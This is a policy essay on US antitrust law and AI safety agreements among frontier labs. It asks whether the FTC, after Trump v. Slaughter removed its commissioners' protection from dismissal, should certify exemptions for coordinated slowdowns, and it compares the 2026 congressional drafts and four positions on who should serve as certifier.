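# The Federal Trade Commission as Certifier of AI Safety Agreements After the Loss of Its Independence

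## AI safety agreements, antitrust law and the proposals to exempt them

An AI safety agreement is a commitment by companies that compete to build and sell advanced AI models to act jointly for safety. They might test each other's models, share reports of accidents, or hold back a kind of system that none of them yet knows how to control. US antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on, and it has no general exception for safety. Some people in the industry and in Congress therefore want the government to clear such agreements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress set up in 1914 with some independence from the President, is one candidate to do this. It lost the legal basis for that independence in June 2026, just as the first bills on these agreements reached Congress.

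### Why an agreement on safety can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would outlaw much ordinary business, so courts use two tests. Most agreements between competitors fall under the rule of reason, which means the judge weighs the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A small group, agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, are illegal per se, which means that once the plaintiff has proved the agreement, the defendants may not try to justify it.

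An agreement among AI companies to stop training or releasing models is, in form, a limit on output. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, treats this as the central difficulty in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). He thinks a court that saw a coordinated pause as an output restriction would condemn it without considering why the companies wanted it.

In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defense for restraining competition. The society's code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price, and the society argued that price competition would produce bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided, in passing the act, that competition serves the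 public. A judge applying the rule of reason therefore considers how a restraint affects competition, and may not consider whether competition is good for the industry in question. The Court added that an industry that thinks itself a special case should take the argument to Congress, which can write an exemption.

The precedent is bad for AI companies, though it may not decide the matter. Felstead points out that the risks of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are party to no transaction, so a court might view a monitored pause more favorably if it begins only when a model fails a test. A company's general counsel can't rely on that. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case recover three times their losses, class actions follow, and state attorneys general may sue even when federal officials decide not to. The risk of years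 of litigation is a reason to refuse an agreement even if the courts would eventually uphold it.

### From shared testing to a slowdown

An earlier article by Felstead, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), lists the main forms of safety agreement: joint testing, incident reporting, research exchange, shared computing power, technical standards and pauses in development. The two legal tests give a rough ranking of these forms by antitrust risk.

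A company that slows down by itself runs the least antitrust risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. But slowing down alone achieves little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month halt to large training runs and collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. Each could reason that it was more careful than its rivals and that stopping would only give them the lead.

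Joint testing and the exchange of safety research carry a modest antitrust risk, because every company stays free to train and release what it likes. Courts would ordinarily apply the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some further protection, since it guarantees that test for qualifying joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss. The risk grows as companies reveal more to each other. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used models already on the market, and Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. Safety testers most want to see unreleased models, but sharing them can reveal a company's product plans to its rivals.

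Common standards and pooled computing power tie the companies together more closely. A standard can settle matters on which they would otherwise compete, and it can shut out a smaller firm that cannot afford to meet it. Courts still tend to weigh the benefits of such arrangements against their harms, so a standard for how to test a model is fairly safe legally, but one for how fast models may improve is riskier.

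The highest-ranked is the slowdown agreement, in which developers agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of models for safety reasons. In the best-developed design, by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They investigate and fix the danger, and resume once the models meet thresholds set beforehand. Felstead compares several versions. The arrangement is easier to defend if each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, although one developer's failed test still suppresses another's output. If the developers sign a formal agreement with each other, it risks being condemned as illegal per se.

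A pause works only if the companies commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating. A plaintiff can use each of these features as evidence that an agreement exists, so a pause with fewer of them is legally safer but less likely to hold.

Even a unilateral promise can lead to an agreement between competitors. OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting a competitor would presumably require the competitor's consent, and the two would then be parties to an arrangement that limits output.

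### Guidance, advisory opinions, notice and certification

People who ask for "clarity" or "a waiver" from the government may have any of four quite different things in mind.

Guidance is a general statement by the enforcers of how they analyze a class of agreements. In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department issued the Collaboration Guidelines, which included "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to harm competition. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 as out of date, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman. In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work among AI labs. New guidelines could state when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason, but they would not bind a court or a private plaintiff.

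An advisory opinion is narrower. It is a written answer from the FTC or its staff to a company that asks whether a particular plan would be lawful. The Justice Department's counterpart is the business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. Either may reassure a company's general counsel, but customers can still sue.

To do more than that, the companies need an exemption (often called a "safe harbor"), which is a rule made by Congress that a stated kind of conduct does not violate the antitrust laws. Under the notice model, Congress describes the exempt conduct, the companies inform an agency of their agreement and go ahead, and they are exempt unless a court or agency later finds otherwise. Under certification, a government body examines the particular agreement and rules on whether it is exempt before the companies act on it. Because the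 companies can rely on this ruling, the certifier has a great deal of power. It can license a cartel or block a safety precaution, so it matters who the certifier is and whom it has to please.

Felstead's "cleanest solution," which is not among the four, is for Congress to order developers to stop when a model crosses a stated threshold. Developers would then be obeying a law, so their stopping could not be called a conspiracy. Felstead rates this the least likely option in the near term.

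The FTC looked suited to certification because of how Congress designed it. It shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and acts mainly under its own statute, which bans unfair methods of competition, including conduct the Sherman Act prohibits. The President nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them for staggered seven-year terms, which are longer than a presidential term. Under the partisan-balance rule, no more than three may come from one party. Commissioners also had removal protection, which meant the President could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. The Attorney General and the head of the Antitrust Division never had this protection. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in Trump v. Slaughter that the President may dismiss FTC commissioners at will.

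### The request of 2026

This was a topic for specialists until the AI companies themselves began to talk about slowing down. In an essay in the first half of the year, the Anthropic Institute discussed AI systems that can design their own successors, and said that Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause would require settling "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

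In September Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the waiver would let competitors hold safety conversations without the conversations themselves creating a legal problem, and governments would only have to permit them, not take part. Amodei also hoped that the leading labs would agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" (quoted in Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Safety conversations are at the bottom of the scale of antitrust risk, but a limit on the rate of progress is a slowdown agreement, which a waiver for conversations would not obviously cover.

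The other chief executives answered quickly. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI posted that Amodei was right. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on pacing and promised to match one of Anthropic's commitments by giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. His statement is legally sound for steps that each company can take by itself, such as giving evaluators access, but it doesn't resolve the antitrust problem for a limit that companies agree on together.

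Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the whole idea. In a reply that Huamani and Chan quote, he wrote that rules for so consequential a technology must not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies" that a waiver shields from antitrust law. Gomez has an interest in objecting because Cohere would be outside the group, but that doesn't make him wrong. When leading firms agree on how fast a technology may advance, they also agree on how fast anyone will overtake them, and antitrust law exists partly to protect the rivals they exclude.

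Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver. The alleged victims are people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Under Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), however, a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by rivals is not enough. It is far from clear that chief executives who praise each other's posts have agreed to anything. Still, consumers can sue without any action by a federal enforcer, so only Congress can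 prevent such cases, and a promise of restraint from the FTC or the Justice Department could not have stopped this one.

### What the two texts would exempt

Members of Congress had drafted exemptions before Amodei's essay. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) on June 18 as an addition to a larger bill. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on July 23 as a free-standing bill. The two proposals share much of their wording, and both take definitions from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which already exempts companies from antitrust law when they warn each other of hacking threats.

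Each proposal has two parts. The first exempts the exchange of information or assistance about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The second covers delaying or limiting AI, and requires companies to give written notice beforehand of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The covered risks include help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human ability to oversee or shut down a system, AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to such harms, and theft or misuse by a "covered nation" such as China. Other risks, such as job losses or fraud, would not qualify.

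The exemption is an affirmative defense in both drafts. A company that is sued must prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk, though other purposes may make up an "insubstantial part". This could be hard to prove for a business about to sell shares or launch a product. The drafts differ on the part of the exemption that covers slowdowns.

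| | Latta amendment, June 18 | Schiff-Banks bill, July 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice | The Attorney General and the FTC | The Assistant Attorney General who heads the Antitrust Division |
| What is exempt | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delaying or limiting AI | Coordinating, or entering into agreements, to delay or limit AI |
| Who may seek an injunction under the text | The Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General |
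| What defeats the protection, apart from failure to prove the defense | The Attorney General or the FTC determines that the companies lack good faith or are otherwise "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts" | The Attorney General demonstrates in court that the conduct is reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall; this opens the way to an injunction |
| When self-improving AI counts as a risk | It creates a "reasonable" risk of another listed harm | It creates a "substantial" risk of another listed harm |

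The Latta amendment would have put the FTC in a strong position. Its text denies immunity if either agency "determines" that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably, and it sets no hearing, deadline or standard of proof for that determination. Two companies could file their notice, slow down together for a year, and then lose their protection because a majority of commissioners had decided against them. The clause does not limit the loss to the agency's own case, so a private plaintiff could presumably take advantage of it too. This is far from certification, since the FTC would approve nothing beforehand, but it would have given the commissioners, and anyone who could direct them, a veto they could use at any time.

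Under the Schiff-Banks bill, a judge settles the dispute. The Attorney General has to bring a case, and wins if the companies fail to prove their defense or if the government shows that the slowdown increases the overall danger. The second ground is unusual in antitrust law because it has nothing to do with competition. It addresses a concern in the Anthropic Institute's essay that a slowdown might let the least careful developers catch up. To apply it, a federal judge would have to decide whether pausing the industry is more dangerous than letting it continue, based on evidence that specialists dispute.

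The Senate bill is broader in one respect, because Schiff and Banks exempt the agreement to delay itself. Latta's second limb protects only an exchange of information or assistance for the purpose of coordinating a delay, so a court could well hold that the talks were exempt and the delay was not. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage and model theft, and says that it explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts. In the bill's text, however, those prohibitions qualify only the limb on sharing information, while the limb on slowdowns relies on the test of exclusive purpose. The release also doesn't mention that companies could agree to delay their models, which is the part of the bill that would change the law most. The supporters it quotes include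 Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and most of them praise the sharing of threat information.

The Senate's version had already dropped the FTC before July 23. Schiff and Banks filed an earlier draft on July 13 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, printed in the Congressional Record on the pages that open with *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). The amendment keeps Latta's narrower wording on slowdowns almost to the letter but sends the notice to the Attorney General alone. The Supreme Court had decided Trump v. Slaughter two weeks before the filing, but there is no evidence that the decision prompted the change. Neither the amendment nor the sponsors' release gives a reason, and the senators could have changed the recipient for many reasons, including a preference for one agency over two.

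Under the Schiff-Banks bill, the FTC could apparently still open its own case against the companies, because the exemption is a defense that they would raise in any antitrust "action or proceeding". But the commission's lawyers would not have the notice, which the bill reserves for the Attorney General's injunction suits and keeps from the public. Only officials whom the President can dismiss would have a right to know that the leading AI companies had agreed to slow down.

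Neither draft creates a certifier. The companies file their notice and may begin at once. No one has to reply, and silence from the Justice Department does not establish whether the agreement is lawful. Both drafts also preserve private suits over conduct outside the exemption, so a company would still learn whether its agreement was lawful by defending it in court, though with a better defense than it has today.

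### The defense bill

Sponsors often attach a proposal to the defense bill because Congress passes one every year. The Senate ordered the Schiff-Banks amendment of July 13 "to lie on the table", which means it was filed and is available for a later vote. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defense legislation earlier in the year, before negotiations. That puts the idea further along than the filing alone would suggest, but a provision in a draft is not yet law, and the headline uses the word "sought".

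When Congress returned after the midterm elections, AI safety bills were among the unfinished business competing for very little time, according to PYMNTS's *Lame Duck Congress Faces Deadline on Cybersecurity and AI Safety Bills* (2026). Amodei published a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation. In early December, lawmakers were still arguing over the contents of the defense bill, and there was no confirmation that the final text would include the clause. Congress had not yet enacted an exemption for slowdown agreements in any bill.

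## Four views on whether the FTC should be the certifier

The bills before Congress follow the notice model. If Congress preferred certification, it would need a certifier, and few people have written about which body that should be. Writers on AI and antitrust mostly argue over whether the companies should get an exemption at all, and writers on the FTC's independence usually focus on mergers or consumer fraud.

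There are four views on who should certify AI safety agreements: the FTC as it stands, an official who openly answers to the President, no one, or the FTC after Congress gives it new safeguards. Opponents of any exemption, who hold the third view, have argued specifically about AI agreements. The arguments for the other three come from the general debate over the FTC and the presidency, and applying them to AI is an inference.

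### The FTC should certify

Telling a safety agreement from a cartel is a competition question, and the FTC has expertise in competition. The American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteur’s Report “The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter”* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 conference at which William Kovacic, a law professor and former FTC chairman, made the general case for the agency's expertise. He said the FTC is the only federal body that handles competition, consumer protection and data protection together, and that it has built up doctrine case by case. He cited a case against the American Medical Association in which the commission found that concern for quality did not justify letting doctors' associations set fees. That experience should make the FTC hard to mislead when AI companies claim that limiting output protects everyone.

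The Justice Department also has antitrust experts, so the case for choosing the FTC instead rests on how it makes decisions. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter (2026) makes that case most fully in *Keynote Remarks*, delivered at the same conference. Slaughter is one of the two Democratic commissioners whom President Trump dismissed in March 2025, and the Supreme Court case bears her name. In her experience, commissioners from both parties had to hear each other's objections before they acted, which improved their decisions and gave the majority a reason to compromise. When they couldn't agree, the losing side published its reasons.

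Slaughter illustrates the value of dissent with two settlements. In 2019 a Republican majority settled a privacy case against Facebook for $5 billion. Slaughter and her fellow Democrat Rohit Chopra published dissents because they thought the settlement was too weak to deter the company. They did not allege corruption, which gave the public some reassurance, because both had seen the file and would have reported any

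corruption they found. In 2025, after the dismissals, the commission settled with Amazon for $2.5 billion just before trial. Amazon had given $2 million to the President's inauguration. Slaughter does not know whether that settlement was a good one or a favor, because by then she could not see the evidence and no other Democrat sat on the commission.

A slowdown agreement would raise the same doubt more strongly. Much of the evidence that a model is dangerous would be confidential, and the companies asking for clearance would be among the richest in the world. If three commissioners cleared the agreement, the other two, having read the same evidence, could tell the public whether they found it weak. The Justice Department has no equivalent. Jon Leibowitz, another former FTC chairman, told the conference that its lawyers no doubt argue vigorously among themselves, but outsiders see none of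 it. Even Andrew Ferguson, who had written more than 400 pages of dissents as a minority commissioner, praised them shortly before the dismissals, when he was already the FTC's chairman. "I think that that adds value," he said.

Decisions with support from both parties also tend to last. Lina Khan, the commission's Democratic chair, worked to win the vote of Christine Wilson, a Republican, when the commission ruled against the merger of the gene-sequencing company Illumina and the cancer-test developer Grail. The appeals court then adopted much of Wilson's reasoning. An AI developer that stops training for a year or more needs a clearance that will survive the next election, and one with votes from both parties is more likely to.

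Another consideration is the certifier's distance from the White House. In *Slaughter v. Trump*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that Congress had wanted to protect a body of experts from "volatile political headwinds". Removal protection covered the President's own appointees as well as the opposing party's. This matters for certification because the majority grants or refuses a clearance, and dissenters can only object. Slaughter cites Joseph Simons, FTC chairman in Trump's first term, who reportedly declined the President's demands to pursue political speech. After the Supreme Court ruled against her, she told reporters that Congress had wanted commissioners to serve as watchdogs, "not as lapdogs of the president", according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC* (2026).

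None of these people was speaking about AI agreements, and their case only partly applies to them. The FTC's economists can estimate what a pause would cost customers and rivals, but other specialists would have to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The Supreme Court also struck down the legal basis for the commission's independence from the White House, so anyone who wants the FTC to certify as it stands must believe that habit, reputation and procedure still preserve some of that independence.

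An independent AI regulator faces the same obstacle. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime for AI under an "independent oversight body", and industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, concludes that such an agency is no longer an option after the ruling.

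### What antitrust experts told the Chamber of Commerce

The best source of specialist opinion on AI agreements in particular is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey of antitrust experts, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), released on November 17. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked how the law should treat an agreement among competing AI firms to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and it offered two answers. The first was that existing principles can already separate genuine safety cooperation from naked restraints, so no exemption is needed. The second was that such agreements are risky whatever the motive, so an exemption or guidance would help.

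The most common answer was to oppose an exemption but welcome guidance from the agencies. One respondent asked for prompt replies to companies that request an FTC advisory opinion or a Justice Department business review letter. At least one would have accepted an exemption. The Chamber printed the answers without names or a count, and it did not ask who should be the certifier. The survey therefore shows that these experts trust the agencies more than they trust Congress to write an exemption, but it gives little evidence of which agency they would choose.

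Two of the answers touch on politics. One respondent preferred guidance to a statute, partly because the agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily and partly because it would be "(even now, arguably) a step removed from direct politicization". The respondent was comparing the agencies with Congress, and did not suggest that the FTC is further from the President than the Justice Department is. Another respondent thought a business review letter suited the problem well, but wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better". This respondent had doubts about both agencies and still chose an instrument that the Justice Department issues, rather than one of the FTC's.

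The respondent who wrote "even now, arguably" also raised a problem for any antitrust agency that certifies. If officials weigh a safety benefit against a loss of competition, they are doing what the Supreme Court arguably ruled out in the Professional Engineers case and working outside their expertise. They would also find it hard to refuse the next industry that cites a good cause, such as jobs or the climate. Congress could fix the legal problem by telling the certifier to weigh safety, but it would have more trouble supplying the expertise.

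The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, has made a more modest request. It asked the FTC and the Justice Department for updated guidance on four kinds of AI collaboration, which include common standards and coordinated safety testing but not a slowdown.

### An official who answers to the President should certify

Whoever exempts a slowdown agreement makes a trade on behalf of the public. Customers wait longer for better products and some companies keep a lead they might have lost, while everyone becomes safer by an amount that no one can measure well. No technical method can settle whether the trade is worth making, so on this view the decision is political, and in a democracy it should belong to someone voters can punish for it. The obvious candidate is the Attorney General, or another official the President can dismiss.

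Supporters of presidential control developed this argument in the fight over independent agencies. *Quo Vadis—Federal Trade Commission?* (Braden, 2026) traces the FTC to progressive thinkers who persuaded Congress that agencies run by "so-called 'experts'" would govern better. Braden, a retired federal judge, is plainly unpersuaded. *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) notes that the independent commissions wrote and enforced rules with the force of law, yet stood outside the chain of presidential accountability that governs the rest of the executive branch. Voters who disliked what a commission did had no one to vote against, because the commissioners were not elected and the President could say they were independent.

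Ferguson took this position on the day of the dismissals. His brief statement, quoted in Truth on the Market's *Termination Tuesday* (2025), began with the premise that the President heads the executive branch and holds its power. In September 2026 Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward defended the role of political appointees in antitrust cases. According to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*, he said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the Justice Department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. His principle would easily cover AI agreements, though he was not discussing them, because an industry-wide clearance has larger political consequences than most antitrust cases.

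Bilal Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, presented a more practical version of this view at the August conference. He thinks the Court decided Trump v. Slaughter correctly as a matter of policy. He argued that many executive agencies function well even though the President can dismiss their heads at will, and that greater openness would let people outside government hold them to account.

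AI adds national security concerns that the general debate lacks. The congressional drafts cover risks such as cyberweapons and theft of a model by China, on which the President's officials have intelligence that a trade commission would not normally see. A pause that might let a foreign rival catch up also involves foreign policy as well as competition. Wilf-Townsend is wary of presidential control over AI but still thinks it would be imprudent for the government to hand its national security reviews to outsiders.

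This argument depends on voters being able to see who decided what, and the Justice Department's record on that is not encouraging. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reported that Woodward took over direct oversight of the Antitrust Division in the summer of 2026 without a formal announcement. The public also would not see the notices that companies file under the Schiff-Banks bill. An official can therefore be fully accountable to the President without voters knowing what the official decided. A President in his second term also will not face the voters again, although his party will.

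Officials could also trade exemptions for other things they want. Wilf-Townsend recounts that in June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its most capable models, the Commerce Secretary ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to them. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether. Anthropic said the order did not detail the security concern behind it. Wilf-Townsend grants that the government had reason to worry about cyberattacks, but he is troubled that it acted alone, under no published standard, and apparently against one company when its competitors may have been in a similar position.

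An administration that can punish a company in this way can also reward one. Wilf-Townsend borrows the economist Luigi Zingales's phrase "Medici vicious circle" for an economy in which companies use market power to gain political power, which then brings them more market power. A certifier who answers to the President could give the largest AI companies permission to stop competing, and those companies would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the President. Supporters of presidential control can reply that an independent commission may also do favors for an industry, and that voters have even less chance of stopping it. That is true, but it supports publicity and judicial review at least as much as it supports presidential control.

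Since the ruling, the FTC might satisfy supporters of presidential control too. The President can now dismiss its members, so he can no longer plausibly disown what they do. These supporters' main remaining objection is that five people share responsibility for a decision, which makes it harder to trace who is responsible than if one person had signed it.

### No one should certify

On September 15, 2026, a few days after Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, Ferguson said at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask Washington for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported the remarks for Reuters as the first public indication of the administration's view.

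Ferguson makes a familiar antitrust argument that regulation can keep newcomers out, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one. He thinks the AI companies are asking for barriers "that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". An exemption would then let the incumbents stop competing with each other. Either request might be innocent by itself, but together they would protect a small group of firms from both new and existing rivals, which is roughly what Aidan Gomez of Cohere had complained of.

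Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. He also noted that President Trump would set AI policy for the federal government. That remark may matter more than his suspicion for the choice of certifier. A chairman who believes the President should set AI policy would presumably want to know the President's wishes before clearing a slowdown, so FTC certification might differ little from White House certification. But the remark was an aside, and a President can set general policy without deciding each case.

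In October the administration made a similar criticism of the AI companies' request to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. It called the request "moat-digging", business slang for protecting a company's profits from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration has not rejected every form of cooperation, though. In September a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

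Some critics share the administration's conclusion but have no confidence in the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They still want the companies to discuss safety, and they propose a structure for those talks to serve "until real leadership arrives in Washington". In their view, the decision about how fast AI should advance belongs to the government.

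Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also doesn't want to leave the pace of AI to the companies. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but observes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. This is a difficulty even if Amodei is sincere, because a pause tends to preserve the companies' ranking at the time it begins, and the leader loses least.

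Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", and she asked Congress to help regulate AI. One of the Chamber's respondents also wanted the government to set rules in advance, arguing that the major developers had already proved they lack the incentive to keep AI safe. Another said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

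Another reason for having no certifier is that the companies may not need one. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the law firm V&E, argues that AI companies have more room for collective safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests, and that several existing avenues offer different degrees of protection and oversight. A respondent to the Chamber thought an ordinary standard-setting organization might be enough.

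OpenAI has behaved as if this were right. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the three companies had been working together for several weeks. OpenAI evidently judged that it could hold those talks without a waiver. That judgment is narrower than the claim that competitors may lawfully agree to limit training, and OpenAI has still been sued. As Stan notes, the consumers' lawsuit cites Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption.

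These opponents agree that the companies should not get an exemption, but on little else. Khan wants the government to regulate AI directly, which would leave the companies less to agree on among themselves. Ferguson also distrusts the companies' request for regulation. If the government granted neither an exemption nor regulation, companies could slow AI only by holding back individually or by signing an agreement and defending it in court. The case against any certifier is therefore strong if a coordinated slowdown is unnecessary or Congress will order one, but much weaker if the danger is real and Congress does nothing.

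### The FTC should certify, but only under new safeguards

Most of the people who praised the FTC's old structure in August do not think it still exists. Slaughter told the conference that the Court had struck down removal protection but had not held transparency, bipartisanship or expertise unconstitutional. She wants Congress to secure those by other means. Applied to AI, her position would be that the FTC is the right body to certify slowdown agreements, but only once Congress has rebuilt it. Neither she nor the other speakers discussed such agreements, so this too is an extension of what they said.

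The strongest support for this view comes from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting FTC chairman who doubts that removal protection did much. She largely agreed with Slaughter about the benefits of the old commission, but attributed them to the FTC's norms, some of which she said were already breaking down under President Biden. She wants Congress to write more specific laws, and cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act as a success with bipartisan support. A law on AI agreements could likewise specify which dangers justify a slowdown and how long one may last. The more precise the law, the less would depend on the loyalties of the commissioners or the President.

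The conference discussed several other measures, including court review of FTC settlements, rules for a commission without a quorum, and equal access to staff for all commissioners. These would be meant to make politically motivated decisions harder to make and easier to detect, but none would stop the President from dismissing a commissioner.

How much protection is necessary depends on how presidents behave. Kovacic described two possible futures. In the hopeful one, presidents rarely use their power to dismiss commissioners, because appeals courts defer to the FTC only as long as they trust its professional judgment, and a commission of loyalists would lose its cases. In the other, presidents of both parties remove anyone who obstructs them, or leave seats empty. Andrew Gavil, a law professor at Howard University, thought future presidents might come to see the value of independent agencies,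 but he also warned that when one president breaks a norm, others may follow. Kovacic's argument about the courts is weaker for certification than for the FTC's ordinary cases, because if a clearance pleased the President and all the companies that asked for it, there might be no one with the standing or the money to challenge it.

A related proposal would put part of the judgment outside the government. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Andrew Freedman calls the ruling an opportunity for independent verification of AI systems. He heads Fathom, an organization with a stake in the idea. Wilf-Townsend makes a more cautious case for having independent auditors do the routine testing while a federal agency keeps the final say. The public could then check the government's claims against expert findings, and a President could not dismiss the auditors "by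 letter on a Friday evening". For a slowdown agreement, auditors could fill the gap in the FTC's expertise by establishing whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the commission would assess the effects on competition. Wilf-Townsend does not propose this use, and he warns that a badly designed system of private auditors could easily be worse than a good public agency.

Congress would have to enact the safeguards, and the President would have to sign a law limiting his own influence unless Congress overrode his veto. A Congress able to do that could probably pass a mandatory stopping rule instead, which Felstead considers the cleanest solution. The safeguards may also make clearance too slow to use. Public comment and judicial review make a clearance trustworthy and are sensible for mergers, but companies that have just discovered a dangerous capability may need an answer within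 days.

### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, since people differ on how much they want elected officials to control. The rest depends on five questions of law and fact.

1. What does an FTC clearance protect? If it binds only the FTC and leaves customers free to sue, the identity of the certifier matters much less than the terms of the exemption.
2. How well has the FTC approved industry rules in the past? Supporters point to its success against anticompetitive agreements. Giving competitors permission in advance is a different job, and an agency may be good at one and poor at the other.
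3. What does the law now allow? The President may dismiss commissioners. It is a further question whether he may dictate their decision in a particular case, and whether Congress may still reserve seats for the other party.
4. Was the commission ever insulated? According to the law firm Weil's *Same as the Old Boss*, the White House had significant influence over the FTC's enforcement and rulemaking priorities even before the ruling. If the old commission was never very independent, the ruling cost it less than Slaughter believes, and the FTC was also a weaker candidate to begin with.
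5. Can safeguards replace removal protection? Court review and published reasons may expose a decision that the President dictated. Whether they can prevent one is less clear, because a commissioner who refuses can still lose the job.

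## What FTC advisory opinions and staff guidance protect today

An advisory opinion is the closest thing to certification that the FTC can offer under existing law. The agency introduced these opinions in 1962 because businesses wanted advice before they broke the law rather than a lawsuit afterwards (Parisi, 2025, *Unlocking the Federal Trade Commission's Advisory Opinions*). AI companies could ask for one now, without new legislation. A favorable opinion would hold back the FTC, but everyone else could still sue.

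### How a request works

The FTC's *Advisory Opinions* rules, 16 CFR 1.1 to 1.4, let any person, partnership or corporation ask the agency, free of charge, about a course of action it proposes to take. The agency has hardly changed these four short sections since 1979. The applicant states its question, cites the law at issue, gives every fact it considers material and names the companies involved.

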